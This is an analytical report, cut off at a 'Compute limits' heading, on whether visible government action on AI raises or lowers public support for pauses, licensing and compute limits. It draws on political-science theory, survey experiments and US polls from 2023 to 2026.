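# Visible regulation and public support for slowing AI development

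## The question and the measures people are asked about

Visible regulatory action on artificial intelligence (AI) is any government step that ordinary people could notice, such as a new law, an enforcement order against a company or a blocked model release. Such steps may change what the public wants next, and there are two competing predictions about how. The first is that seeing the government act convinces people that the danger is real and that officials can do something about it, which makes them more willing to accept measures that slow AI development. The second is that people conclude someone is dealing with the problem and stop asking for more.

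Both could hold at once, for different people or for different kinds of action. Few researchers have tested them directly for AI. To do so, they would show some people a real government step, keep it from others, and compare how many in each group then support a slowdown. For now, we have to rely on related evidence: polls on AI policy, surveys of trust, experiments on related questions, and records of opinion before and after real policies, some of them on COVID-19 or climate change. Much of this evidence is easy to misread because "slowing AI" can refer to several policies and "support" to several attitudes.

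### Pauses, licensing and compute limits

A slowdown measure is any policy that delays AI development for safety. A pause is a temporary halt to developing AI systems above some level of capability. Licensing requires developers to get official approval before training or releasing a powerful model. A compute limit is a legal cap on the computing power, or "compute", that developers may use to train or run AI systems.

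A pause is easy to put in a poll question but awkward to write into law, because nobody knows what a model will be able to do before it is trained (Barnett, *The Closing Window*, 2026). A government that wants to stop at some level of capability therefore needs a proxy it can check in advance, usually compute. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a calculation, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the total used in training as a key determinant of what a model can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty on this basis. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller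 ones alone. That ceiling is low, about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. The halt might also last decades, which is probably not what most people picture when pollsters describe a pause as "temporary".

The losses from a pause fall first on AI companies and their investors. Scher and colleagues concede that there would be wider losses too: useful capabilities could arrive late or never, inspections could leak secrets, and the United States would lose its lead. Their treaty would spare current users by letting people keep using existing models. Barnett wants the same exemption and expects the losses from restraint to grow as economies, armies and private lives come to depend on AI.

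A country that pauses alone also risks losing ground to rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US-only pause would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A longer pause needs an agreement between countries, with monitoring to deter cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this as a game between two countries and finds that cooperation can hold only while that monitoring costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project would need less and less time to reach the level at which development was paused, and the other side would have less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation can last until month 18.9.

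Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer. The scheme in *Certified Safe* (2024) copies how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. A firm must obtain authorisation before a very large training run. Its application includes details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how the model's capabilities will progress, and evidence of security. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for legal release, and the firm plans experiments to meet each one. If the results satisfy the regulator, it gives the firm a document setting out the conditions of use and the safety duties that continue after release.

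Governments can require approval at different stages. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers training, the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can copy once they are public) and access through an API, which lets outside programs use a model on the company's own servers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues against waiting for release because thieves may take a model earlier and companies often use models internally first. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of the bills before the US Congress in December 2026, would require approval before release.

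How much licensing slows AI development depends on the regulator. An agency that approved every application within a week would delay almost nothing, so a respondent who favours licensing has not necessarily endorsed a slowdown. Applicants have to pay for the tests and wait for approval, which is hardest on small firms. *Frontier AI Regulation* recommends subsidies for small firms and warns that regulation can strengthen the companies already in the lead.

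A compute limit reaches further down the supply chain. To enforce theirs, Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect universities and modest companies as well as the largest ones. A fixed cap also weakens as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model needs 10²⁴ FLOP today, an equivalent in two years would need about 10²³ at the slow rate, still within the range where the treaty requires approval. At the fast rate it would need less than 3 × 10²⁰, and its maker would not have to report it. Officials would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research on algorithms, which would shift some of the burden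 to scientists. No current American bill sets a cap like this. The nearest is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would let a federal office hold companies to limits on the growth of capabilities or on the inputs to development.

All of this depends on an institution with staff, information and legal powers. Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same machinery as halting it, though schemes that rely on lawsuits or company reports need less. A regulator needs expertise as much as powers, and *Frontier AI Regulation* warns that one without it knows less than the firms it oversees, which invites weak enforcement and capture, where the regulator serves the industry. Some of the machinery does not exist yet. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort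 to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Voters can see without following the engineering that a pause nobody can enforce holds back the companies that obey it and does little about the danger.

### Four attitudes that polls can blur

Concern is a judgement about AI itself. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites an August 2023 survey in which 52% of US adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. People can feel that way and still not want the government to act, perhaps because they think intervention would make matters worse.

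Supporting regulation in general commits a respondent to very little. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in seven countries whether they agreed that "AI requires regulation", and a person could agree with either a labelling rule or a ban on training in mind. Someone who agrees before a law passes also has every reason to agree afterwards, so the answers would hardly change if the public came to think the existing rules were sufficient. By contrast, the share of people who say the government does "too little" can fall just because the government has done more, even if people's idea of the right amount has not changed.

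Support for a named slowdown measure is more informative, provided one reads the whole question. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% of Americans in the summer of 2025 favoured a temporary pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". A respondent who hears of a strong new law could decide that this condition is met and stop supporting the pause, without being any less worried. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports a question with a different condition, that the technology be proven safe, which a law alone would not satisfy. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, so the levels of support it reports deserve some caution, but the difference within its own poll is still informative, with 73% wanting "slow, heavily regulated"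 development and 64% wanting an immediate pause.

Willingness to accept losses is the hardest of the four to measure. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a Gallup survey that partly measures it. Eighty per cent of US adults said the government should maintain rules for safety and data security even if AI capabilities then developed more slowly, and 9% preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules. But anyone who wants a slowdown would count slower development as a gain. A stricter question would name something the respondent stands to lose, such as retirement savings in technology shares or a medical treatment that arrives years later.

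Small changes in wording affect the results even when the subject stays the same. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* compares two results from 2023. In one survey, 49% of Americans said AI development was too fast, and in another, 72% said they preferred to slow it down. The first survey let people answer that the pace was fine, and 30% did. If the first question were asked before a policy change and the second after it, the difference would look like a rise in support even if opinion had not changed.

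### Competence, honesty and shared values

Trust in an institution also has parts. One is perceived competence, which is how able people think the institution is to make and enforce rules. People may hold separate views of its honesty and of whether it shares their values or takes their side.

Surveys from 2023 in the review by Dreksler and colleagues illustrate the difference between doubting a regulator's competence and doubting its motives. Most people doubted competence, with 63% in the United States and 66% in the United Kingdom saying that government regulators lacked an adequate understanding of emerging technologies. Separately, 82% of US voters agreed that technology executives cannot be trusted to regulate their own industry. This looks more like a doubt about motives, since presumably few voters think these executives are ignorant of AI. The two doubts might also lead people to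 favor different remedies. Someone who thinks an agency is honest but lacks expertise might want it to have more staff, or might give up on licensing altogether. Someone who thinks the same agency is skilled but too close to the industry might prefer a flat ban that leaves officials little discretion.

Both a general question about "trust in government" and a question about whom people would put in charge mix these doubts together. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, had 2,000 US adults choose among six arrangements for managing powerful AI, including the US government, a private company and no oversight. Respondents preferred multinational and public-private partnerships. They may think such partnerships are more capable, or they may like having partners who watch one another, but it is impossible to tell which from their choices alone.

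Perceived capacity can also differ from real capacity. Opinion can respond only to what people perceive, but a slowdown's success depends on what the institution can do. In June 2026 an executive order by President Trump sought to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department that would evaluate advanced models. According to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*, the center had no funding without approval from Congress. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* describes a bill that would authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. Someone who saw only the news of the order might well have credited the government with an ability it did not have. People can also underestimate real capacity, since few voters will ever hear of the officials who add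 to it by quietly tracking chip shipments.

### What each kind of study can show

In a poll, researchers ask a sample of people fixed questions and weight the answers so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age and education. Verasight surveyed 1,509 adults and gave a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 2.5 points, and the weighting probably accounts for the rest. The margin does not cover errors from bad wording or from respondents who form an opinion on the spot. A single poll also shows almost nothing about cause. Government action could have raised public concern or partly eased it, and either would be compatible with 67% support for a pause.

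In a correlational survey, researchers ask the same people many questions and check which answers go together. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds*, used a 2023 survey to relate trust and perceived risk to support for AI regulation. Researchers usually fit a regression, which in effect compares people who differ in trust but match on the other traits in the data. Unmeasured traits can still produce a correlation, and so can reverse causation, if people come to trust a government because it regulates as they wish. The absence of a correlation is also hard to interpret. Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in government did not predict agreement that AI requires regulation. Trust may be irrelevant, or it may have two effects that cancel out, if trusting people expect rules to work better but also feel less need for them.

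A randomised survey experiment removes much of this doubt. In the simplest design, a computer randomly assigns each respondent one of two texts, such as a news item about a regulator that blocked a model or an item on something unrelated, and then everyone answers the same question. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured, so a difference larger than sampling error must come from the text. In a conjoint experiment, respondents compare proposals whose features vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people, varying whether a proposal favoured safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules. Respondents chose proposals favouring safety 12 percentage points more often than those favouring innovation, about four times the gap on either of the other features. This is good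 evidence about what people like in a proposal, but it cannot show how earlier action changes demand for more, because the experiment did not vary what governments had already done. Survey experiments are also brief, with people answering minutes after they read a paragraph, and those who already knew the news may not react to it again.

Before-and-after studies trade that control for realism. Researchers ask the same question on both sides of a real event, either of fresh samples or, better, of the same people. The plain difference mixes the event with everything else that happened in between, so the stronger versions subtract the change in a comparison group that the policy did not reach:

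effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

Here A is support where the government acted, B is support where it did not, and 1 and 2 mark the times before and after. If support for licensing rose from 50% to 58% in a country with a new law and from 50% to 55% in a similar country without one, the estimate would be 3 points. This estimate depends on the assumption that support would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries. That is a strong assumption for AI, because opinion has shifted quickly for other reasons. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, which Dreksler and colleagues link to more capable systems, wider attention and people's own experience of AI. If Congress had passed a major AI law that spring, a simple comparison of the two figures would have attributed the whole 14-point rise to it. Asking identical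 questions over many years would help to separate a law's effect from the existing trend. Dreksler and colleagues say that such data are scarce and that governments and research institutions should fund their collection.

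## How government action could raise or lower support

Most theories about how government action changes public demand are older than AI policy. Political scientists developed some to explain how spending and welfare programmes change what voters want, and psychologists developed others to explain how people cope with problems they do not understand. Several of the mechanisms they describe could affect the same person at once, with some raising support for slowing AI development and others lowering it.

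### Demand for more depends on what already exists

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, began with the way American pollsters ask about public spending. They ask whether the country spends "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" on defence, for example, so respondents have to compare what they want with what they think the government already does. Wlezien wrote the comparison as

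R = P* − P

where R is demand for more policy, P* is the level of policy the public prefers and P is the current level. Few people have an exact spending figure in mind, so P* stands for the position of the median person on a scale from wanting less to wanting more. If the government raises P while P* stays the same, R falls. A heating thermostat works the same way, switching off when the room reaches the chosen temperature, so political scientists call this fall in demand a thermostatic response.

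Wlezien tested the idea on US defence spending and five social programmes, using surveys from 1973 to 1991. He measured R as the share of people answering "too little" minus the share answering "too much". No survey recorded P*, the preferred level of spending, so for defence he substituted the share of Americans who disliked the Soviet Union minus the share who liked it, because a greater threat should raise the amount of defence people want. Demand for more spending fell when the government appropriated more money and rose when it appropriated less, and it also changed with P*. With AI, an alarming new model might raise P* just as a new law raises P.

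A hypothetical example shows how easily this can mislead. On a scale of strictness from 0 to 100, the existing AI rules score 20, compulsory safety tests 50 and licensing 75. Of 100 voters, 20 prefer the existing rules, 40 prefer compulsory tests and 40 prefer licensing. The government then makes tests compulsory, and no voter's preference changes.

| Voters | Preferred level (P*) | R before the law (P = 20) | R after the law (P = 50) |
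|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | −30 |
| 40 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| 40 | 75 | 55 | 25 |

Before the law, 80 voters say the government should do more, and afterwards only 40 do. The 40 who changed their answer are as worried as before, but now they have what they asked for. If the government repealed the law, they would ask for more again. The drop could be mistaken for complacency, but complacency would mean a fall in P*, for example if the voters who wanted licensing decided that tests were enough.

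Asking about a named measure does not fully solve the problem. Before the law, the middle group would probably accept licensing, because 75 is closer to their ideal of 50 than 20 is. After the law, they would reject it because they would already have their ideal. Support for licensing would fall from 80 to 40 even though nobody's preferences had changed. A pollster could avoid this by asking people to choose among all three levels, which would give 20, 40 and 40 both before and after the law.

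The thermostatic effect occurs only if people notice what the government does. Wlezien expected it to be strongest where policy is clear and the news media report on it. A defence budget, a single figure published every year, is much easier to follow than a set of AI rules. The June 2026 order for an unfunded AI centre could therefore have reduced public demand as much as a working regulator would. A strict rule that nobody hears about would not reduce it at all.

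### How one policy can build support for another

Policy feedback is the effect of an existing policy on later public opinion and politics. In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, Pierson (1993) distinguished two kinds. Policies give people resources and incentives, and also information that they use to interpret politics. American Civil War pensions are an example of the first kind, because veterans who received them organised to demand better ones.

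This kind of feedback is probably weak for AI regulation, since few voters would draw an income from it, apart from people such as auditors, safety testers and the regulator's own staff. Regulation can also prompt its opponents to organise. Pierson cites research on the American regulations of the early 1970s, which applied to many industries at once and so made executives more aware of their common interests. The executives founded or revived lobbying groups such as the Business Roundtable. A broad AI law could similarly unite companies that now compete.

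Regulation seems more likely to affect public opinion through information. In *The Consequences of Public Policy for Democratic Citizenship* (2004), Mettler and Soss wrote that policies can define who belongs to a political community, unite or divide groups, build or weaken civic skills, frame problems, and encourage or discourage participation. Framing is the most relevant to AI. A licensing law would put powerful models in the same category as aircraft and medicines, which companies may not sell until regulators have checked them. People who had thought of AI as ordinary software might then find a pause less strange.

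A policy can also serve as proof that rules work. Someone who thinks officials are incapable of enforcing a licensing scheme has little reason to accept its costs. Then a regulator blocks a model, and the company obeys, fixes the fault and releases a safer version. The person's estimate of the regulator's competence goes up, and so does the expected benefit of licensing. Roughly, a measure is worth supporting when

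chance that it works × harm it would prevent > cost

If the harm is 100 and the cost is 30, someone who gives the measure a 20% chance of working should oppose it, and someone who gives it a 40% chance should support it.

Pierson discusses a similar process, which he calls policy learning. Officials who had used social insurance for one kind of risk tended to use it again for others. The lesson can also be negative. American reformers saw Civil War pensions as scandalous political patronage, which helped hold back federal social spending until the New Deal. Both examples concern officials and reformers more than ordinary voters, and Pierson doubts that learning explains as much as proponents of the idea think. People often disagree about whether a policy succeeded, and they tend to fit new information to what they already believe. If a regulator blocked the release of an AI system, supporters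 of regulation might think it had prevented harm, while opponents might think it had overreacted.

Voters respond only if they notice an outcome and can trace it to a government decision, two conditions Pierson takes from the political scientist Douglas Arnold. These conditions are a problem for AI safety because a successful rule prevents accidents, and voters may not notice accidents that do not happen. An order against a named company is easier to notice than a reporting requirement, but visibility also has risks. NASA's choice of a crewed space shuttle drew more attention to each flight. Supporters of that choice hoped the attention would strengthen the space programme, but the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* then badly damaged the agency's reputation.

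### What people infer about the danger

Official action can also change how dangerous people think AI is. Most people cannot test a model, so when officials block one, the public may infer that the officials know something worrying (the "danger signal").

How far a regulator's decision to block a model should change people's beliefs depends on what they think of the officials. Someone who thinks that 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that the regulator will block 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones, expects it to block 16 dangerous models and 16 safe ones. On hearing that the regulator has blocked a particular model, this person should raise their estimate of the chance that it is dangerous from 20% to 50%. Someone who thinks the regulator blocks models for political reasons, at the same rate whether or not they are dangerous, should stay at 20%. People who were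 already certain that the model was dangerous, or that it was safe, should not change their beliefs. The danger signal should therefore be strongest among people who are unsure about AI and think the officials are well informed and act on evidence.

Mild government action can lower support for slowing AI development. The blog post *Robin, Radon, and Regulation* describes an argument from a 2003 paper on warning labels by the economist Robin Hanson. He argues that safety regulators usually care more about safety than the public does, so if they warn people but leave them free to choose, the danger is probably modest. By the same reasoning, a voluntary testing scheme could make AI seem safer, even if its designers were very worried and couldn't get anything stronger.

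Assuring people that something is safe can also make them see it as riskier. Zagidullin (2009) explored this idea in *Why Safety Assurances Lead to Higher Perceptions of Risk*. If a minister announces that a new model is safe, people who had never worried about it may wonder why anyone needed to check.

In the reassurance effect, people hear the same news as in the danger signal, that the government has acted, but they conclude that the remaining danger is smaller and so expect less benefit from further measures, which lowers P* in Wlezien's terms. In the earlier example, a person who gave licensing a 40% chance of preventing a harm of 100 supported it at a cost of 30. If a new law convinces that person that the remaining harm is only 50, the expected benefit falls to 20, and they should now oppose licensing.

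People can reasonably feel reassured by a law that has made AI safer, but they are mistaken if they credit a weak law with a large effect. A blocked release may also lead someone to conclude both that AI is more dangerous than they had thought and that the government is dealing with it.

### Weaker substitutes and dependence on government

Crowding out is a fall in support for a strong measure caused by a weaker or voluntary one. The simplest explanation is that people start comparing the strong measure with the weak one instead of with no measure at all. If company safety tests already prevent half of the harm that licensing would prevent, adding licensing would prevent only the other half, and its costs may be as high as before. This is what happened to the middle group of voters in the table, and it can happen without anyone being misled.

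Companies have a reason to make voluntary commitments if these reduce public demand for regulation. Egorov and Harstad, in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled a game between a firm, activists and a regulator. When the regulator might step in, the firm regulates itself to prevent public regulation, and activists start and continue boycotts to make it more likely. Their model does not include the effect on public opinion, but it suggests that firms would tend to make voluntary commitments when pressure for regulation is unusually high. If a before-and-after study finds that demand later fell, some of that fall might have happened without the commitments.

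Compensatory control is a more psychological explanation of why demand might fall. Aaron Kay and colleagues proposed in *God and the Government* (2008) that people who feel they lack control over their lives make up for it by believing more strongly in outside sources of order. In their experiments, lowering people's sense of control increased their belief in a controlling God and their defence of the existing social and political system.

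Shepherd and Kay, in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, extended this to issues that people find hard to understand. They proposed that people who feel uninformed also feel helpless, and so come to depend on the government. In their account, distrusting something one depends on is uncomfortable, so these people trust the government more and then avoid information that might upset that trust.

Shortly after the 2008 recession, 58 Canadians read either a simple or a complex account of how the economy works. From a list of 18 things they could do to get through the recession, readers of the complex account ticked about five and the others about seven. Readers of the complex account also felt more dependent on the government, trusted it more to manage the economy (4.9 against 3.7 on a nine-point scale) and were keener to avoid economic news.

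Shepherd and Kay found that urgency can make people avoid subjects they find complicated. They told some of 163 Americans that the United States had 40 years of oil left, and the rest that it had 240. People who found energy policy complicated were more inclined to avoid the subject than people who found it simple, but only if they had heard the 40-year figure. In another experiment, with 197 Americans, a complex account of the economy made those most affected by the recession avoid negative and vague headlines about it, but not positive ones. AI is at least as complicated as energy policy. If people respond to it in the same way, warnings that stress how complex and urgent the danger is could drive away the people they are meant to reach.

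The evidence for this mechanism is not strong. Several of the experiments had about 50 participants, and some of the main results only just reached statistical significance. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, including Kay, repeated one of the original 2008 experiments with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States; the original had about nine people in each group. Their paper, *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (2019), reports moderate to strong evidence that lowering people's sense of control did not affect belief in a controlling God. They did not repeat the experiment on defending the political system, so that result may still hold, but there is now less reason to be confident in it.

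Even if compensatory control is real, it doesn't necessarily reduce support for a slowdown. Kay and colleagues also found, across 67 countries, that people who felt less control over their lives were more in favour of government control. Someone who depends on the government might welcome licensing because it puts officials in charge. The safer prediction is that such people will support whatever the government is already doing, so they would resist a pause while the government opposed it and defend one once the government had adopted it.

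### Adding the two paths together

Many of these mechanisms work by changing how competent people think the government is or how dangerous they think AI is. The total effect of an action on support can then be written as the sum of two paths:

ΔS = aΔC + bΔD

Here ΔS is the change in support for a slowdown measure, ΔC is the change in the government's perceived competence, and ΔD is the change in the perceived danger of AI. The weights a and b are the changes in support for each one-point increase in perceived competence and perceived danger, respectively. Both are assumed to be positive, meaning that people are more willing to support a slowdown when they think the government can manage it and when they think AI is dangerous.

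Suppose, using invented weights, that support rises by a = 0.3 points for each point of perceived competence and by b = 0.5 points for each point of perceived danger. An enforcement order that raises perceived competence by 10 points then adds 3 points of support. If the order also reassures people, support rises by only 1 point when perceived danger falls by 4, doesn't change when it falls by 6, and drops by 1 when it falls by 8. Support drops whenever perceived danger falls by more than a/b, or 0.6, points for each point of competence gained. If the order raises perceived danger instead, both effects increase support. A botched action can also increase support. If perceived competence falls by 10 points and perceived danger rises by 8, support changes by −3 + 4 = +1.

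The paths are also connected, because a competent government is itself a reason to feel safer. To include this, let

ΔD = s − rΔC

where s is the danger signal and r is the amount of reassurance that each extra point of competence brings. Substituting this into the first formula gives

ΔS = (a − br)ΔC + bs

With r = 0.8, the term in brackets is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Greater competence would then reduce support overall, even though people who think the government is more competent are more supportive than others who see the same danger.

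Two surveys of the same public could therefore report opposite results. A regression that controls for perceived danger estimates a, which is positive here, while one that omits it estimates a − br, which is negative. If a and br were equal, the second regression would find no relationship. This may be why Lundgren and Tallberg's survey found none for trust.

Adding the paths is a simplification, because the earlier rule for when a measure is worth supporting multiplies the chance of success by the harm. Under that rule, competence should matter little to someone who sees no danger in AI, and the weight a would be larger in groups that are more worried. The formula also leaves out the thermostatic response, which can reduce demand for more regulation without changing C or D.

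### When trust depends on how well regulators perform

Reassurance does the most damage if people relax merely because a regulator exists. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models what changes when people watch what the regulator does. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy others who are doing better instead of calculating the best move. Users choose whether to adopt an AI system, developers whether to pay for safety, and regulators whether to pay for enforcement. "Trust" here means adopting AI, so the model bears only indirectly on support for a slowdown.

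In the basic version of the model, regulators receive funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not they enforce the rules. Enforcement costs money and brings in no extra funding, so regulators stop enforcing, and developers then stop paying for safety. Users keep adopting AI only if even unsafe systems benefit them. Heavier fines do not help, because no regulator imposes them.

Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers works better but can lead to a cycle. When enforcement makes developers behave safely, regulators have nobody to catch and earn no rewards, so they stop enforcing. Unsafe development then returns, and enforcement becomes worthwhile again.

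Alalawi and colleagues then let users see each regulator's reputation and adopt AI only if it is good. A regulator that cuts corners now loses its funding. When all developers comply, the regulator's gain from enforcing is

Fx − c

where F is the funding from full adoption, x is the share of users who adopt AI on this condition and c is the cost of enforcement. In their simulations F was 4. With c at 0.5, enforcement pays as soon as more than one user in eight adopts AI, and the model could settle into full trust, active enforcement and safe development. With c at 5, enforcement costs more than even full adoption brings in, and conditional trust was not enough to secure safe development.

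The model is only loosely comparable to public opinion, because legislatures fund most real regulators and voters usually know little about how well an agency performs. Users in the model also cannot ask for stricter rules or a pause. Alalawi and colleagues suggest adding a population of academics and commentators who would tell users how effective regulation is. The model is still a reason to ask what kind of reassurance a visible action produces, because reassured people give a regulator a reason to do its job only if they would change their minds on learning that it was failing.

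### What each mechanism predicts

The thermostatic response, the reassurance effect and crowding out are equally good explanations for a fall in the share of people who want the government to "do more". To tell them apart, researchers also need to ask people how dangerous they think AI is, how competent they think the government is and which level of regulation they would choose. The table lists what each mechanism should produce after a visible regulatory action and what result would count against it.

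| Mechanism | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostatic response | Fewer people who know of the action want "more"; their preferred level and perceived danger stay the same | The preferred level falls too |
| Policy feedback | Support grows over years, mainly where people see results and credit the government | Years of visible results leave support unchanged |
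| Proof that rules can work | Perceived competence and support rise after a success and fall after a failure | Support moves the same way after both |
| Danger signal | Perceived danger and support rise, most among unsure people who think officials acted on evidence | People who see a purely political motive react just as strongly |
| Reassurance effect | Perceived danger falls, then the preferred level and support | Support falls while perceived danger stays the same |
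| Crowding out | Support for a strong measure falls after a weaker one, most among people who prefer something in between | Hearing about the weaker measure makes no difference |
| Compensatory control | People who find AI confusing and urgent trust the government more, avoid worrying news and defend existing policy | Confusion makes people more critical or more curious |
| Trust that depends on performance | News of poor enforcement reduces trust and the use of AI | People trust a failing regulator as much as an effective one |

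## What polls find about pauses, licences and compute limits

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, and 64% held this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said it was "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

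Other polls give somewhat different levels. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of US adults chose "too quickly" in February 2026. Another 16% were not sure, and fewer people than in the AP-NORC poll said the pace was right (19%) or too slow (2%). Undecided people may therefore tend to say the pace is fine when a poll has no option for being unsure. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* on a poll of voters in which only half said AI was moving too fast.

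Someone who gives that answer has not chosen a remedy. They could want anything from slightly stricter testing to a permanent ban.

### Pauses

When pollsters ask about a pause by itself, about two-thirds of Americans usually support it. In Verasight's survey of July and August 2025, 67% favoured one (36% strongly and 31% somewhat), 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure. Verasight told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the pause and mentioned no critics or drawbacks, which may have won over people who had never thought about it.

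The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents supported an immediate pause. Bryson Gillette, the consultancy that ran the survey, interviewed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and describes the method in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that could improve themselves and outmanoeuvre human organisations. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks, and they rated a list of benefits and risks. Their answers are probably closer to what people think after a short briefing than to what they think without one.

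Respondents in that survey rated each approach to AI separately, so they could support several that conflict. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported "heavily regulated" development, the group's most popular approach, so at least a few must have supported both. Another question in the survey avoided this overlap by asking for a single position on superhuman AI. About 30% said nobody should ever develop it, and about 34% said nobody should until it is safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

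More recent polls had similar results. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), 68% of voters supported a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence. Those supporters may favour only the pause or only the ban. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all.

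Naming a politician may also affect the answers. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), a random half of respondents read that Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund, and the other half read that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it, a difference about as large as chance alone could produce.

Polls from 2023 provide a rough baseline. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports 69% support for a six-month pause. Another 2023 estimate, based on more neutral wording, put support for a pause on AI research at 51%, with 25% opposed and 20% neutral. This 18-point gap is larger than any difference between the 2023 AIMS figure and the 2025 figures, so these polls cannot show whether support for a pause has grown.

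The polls also differ on when the pause would end. Verasight's would last until stronger regulations were in place, the Future of Life Institute's until developers had proved the technology safe, and the AIMS survey's for six months. Yet support was between 64% and 69% for all three, so many respondents may have been reacting to the general idea of a pause and paying little attention to its terms. A pollster could check by asking half the sample Verasight's question without the words about regulation. If support stayed at 67%, a new law that met Verasight's condition would be less likely to reduce support for a pause.

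Support for a pause is much lower when people can choose a milder option. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave US adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people who say yes to a pause would apparently be content with a slowdown.

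### Approval before release

Polls about licensing mostly concern the release of a model, and few describe a full licence. The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that takes positions on AI policy, asked several such questions in a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 (full wording in *AI Toplines*, 2026). Sixty-five per cent wanted to require companies to submit their most advanced models for government review before release, and 22% preferred to leave this voluntary. When the institute compared a formal review to the way officials review new drugs, 68% chose it and 20% chose to rely mostly on companies' own tests. In a 2023 estimate, 70% wanted AI regulation like that of the US Food and Drug Administration.

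A government can review a model without having the power to block its release, so a compulsory review is not necessarily a licence. Verasight asked about that power in its survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026. Eighty-one per cent supported letting the federal government block a system's release "if it is found to pose a risk", and 89% wanted independent evaluators to review the most powerful systems before deployment.

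These figures probably overstate firm support, because Verasight didn't offer a "not sure" option and undecided respondents had to pick a side. Another question in the survey, which did offer that option, asked who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. On that question, 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies, and 35% were not sure.

The question about blocking a release also describes an easy case, in which someone has already found a risk. Regulators face a harder decision when nobody has shown a model to be either dangerous or safe. A licensing scheme would keep such a model off the market until its developer justified releasing it. Verasight's respondents may have had in mind a government that steps in only once it has evidence of danger.

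The AI Policy Institute came closer to this burden of proof when it asked whether companies should refrain from building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Eighty-two per cent agreed and 8% disagreed. The restriction would apply before a model exists, so it is more like approval for training than for release. But the question did not specify who would judge the demonstration, so respondents could agree while expecting companies to judge it themselves.

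Support also depends on who does the testing. In the same survey, 59% supported safety tests by the federal government, while 71% supported a bill that would require companies to conduct tests before release. The bill was supported by 72% of both Republicans and Democrats, but 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported the government tests. The Trump administration would have run those tests, so some Democrats may have objected to the officials in charge rather than to testing itself.

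### Compute limits

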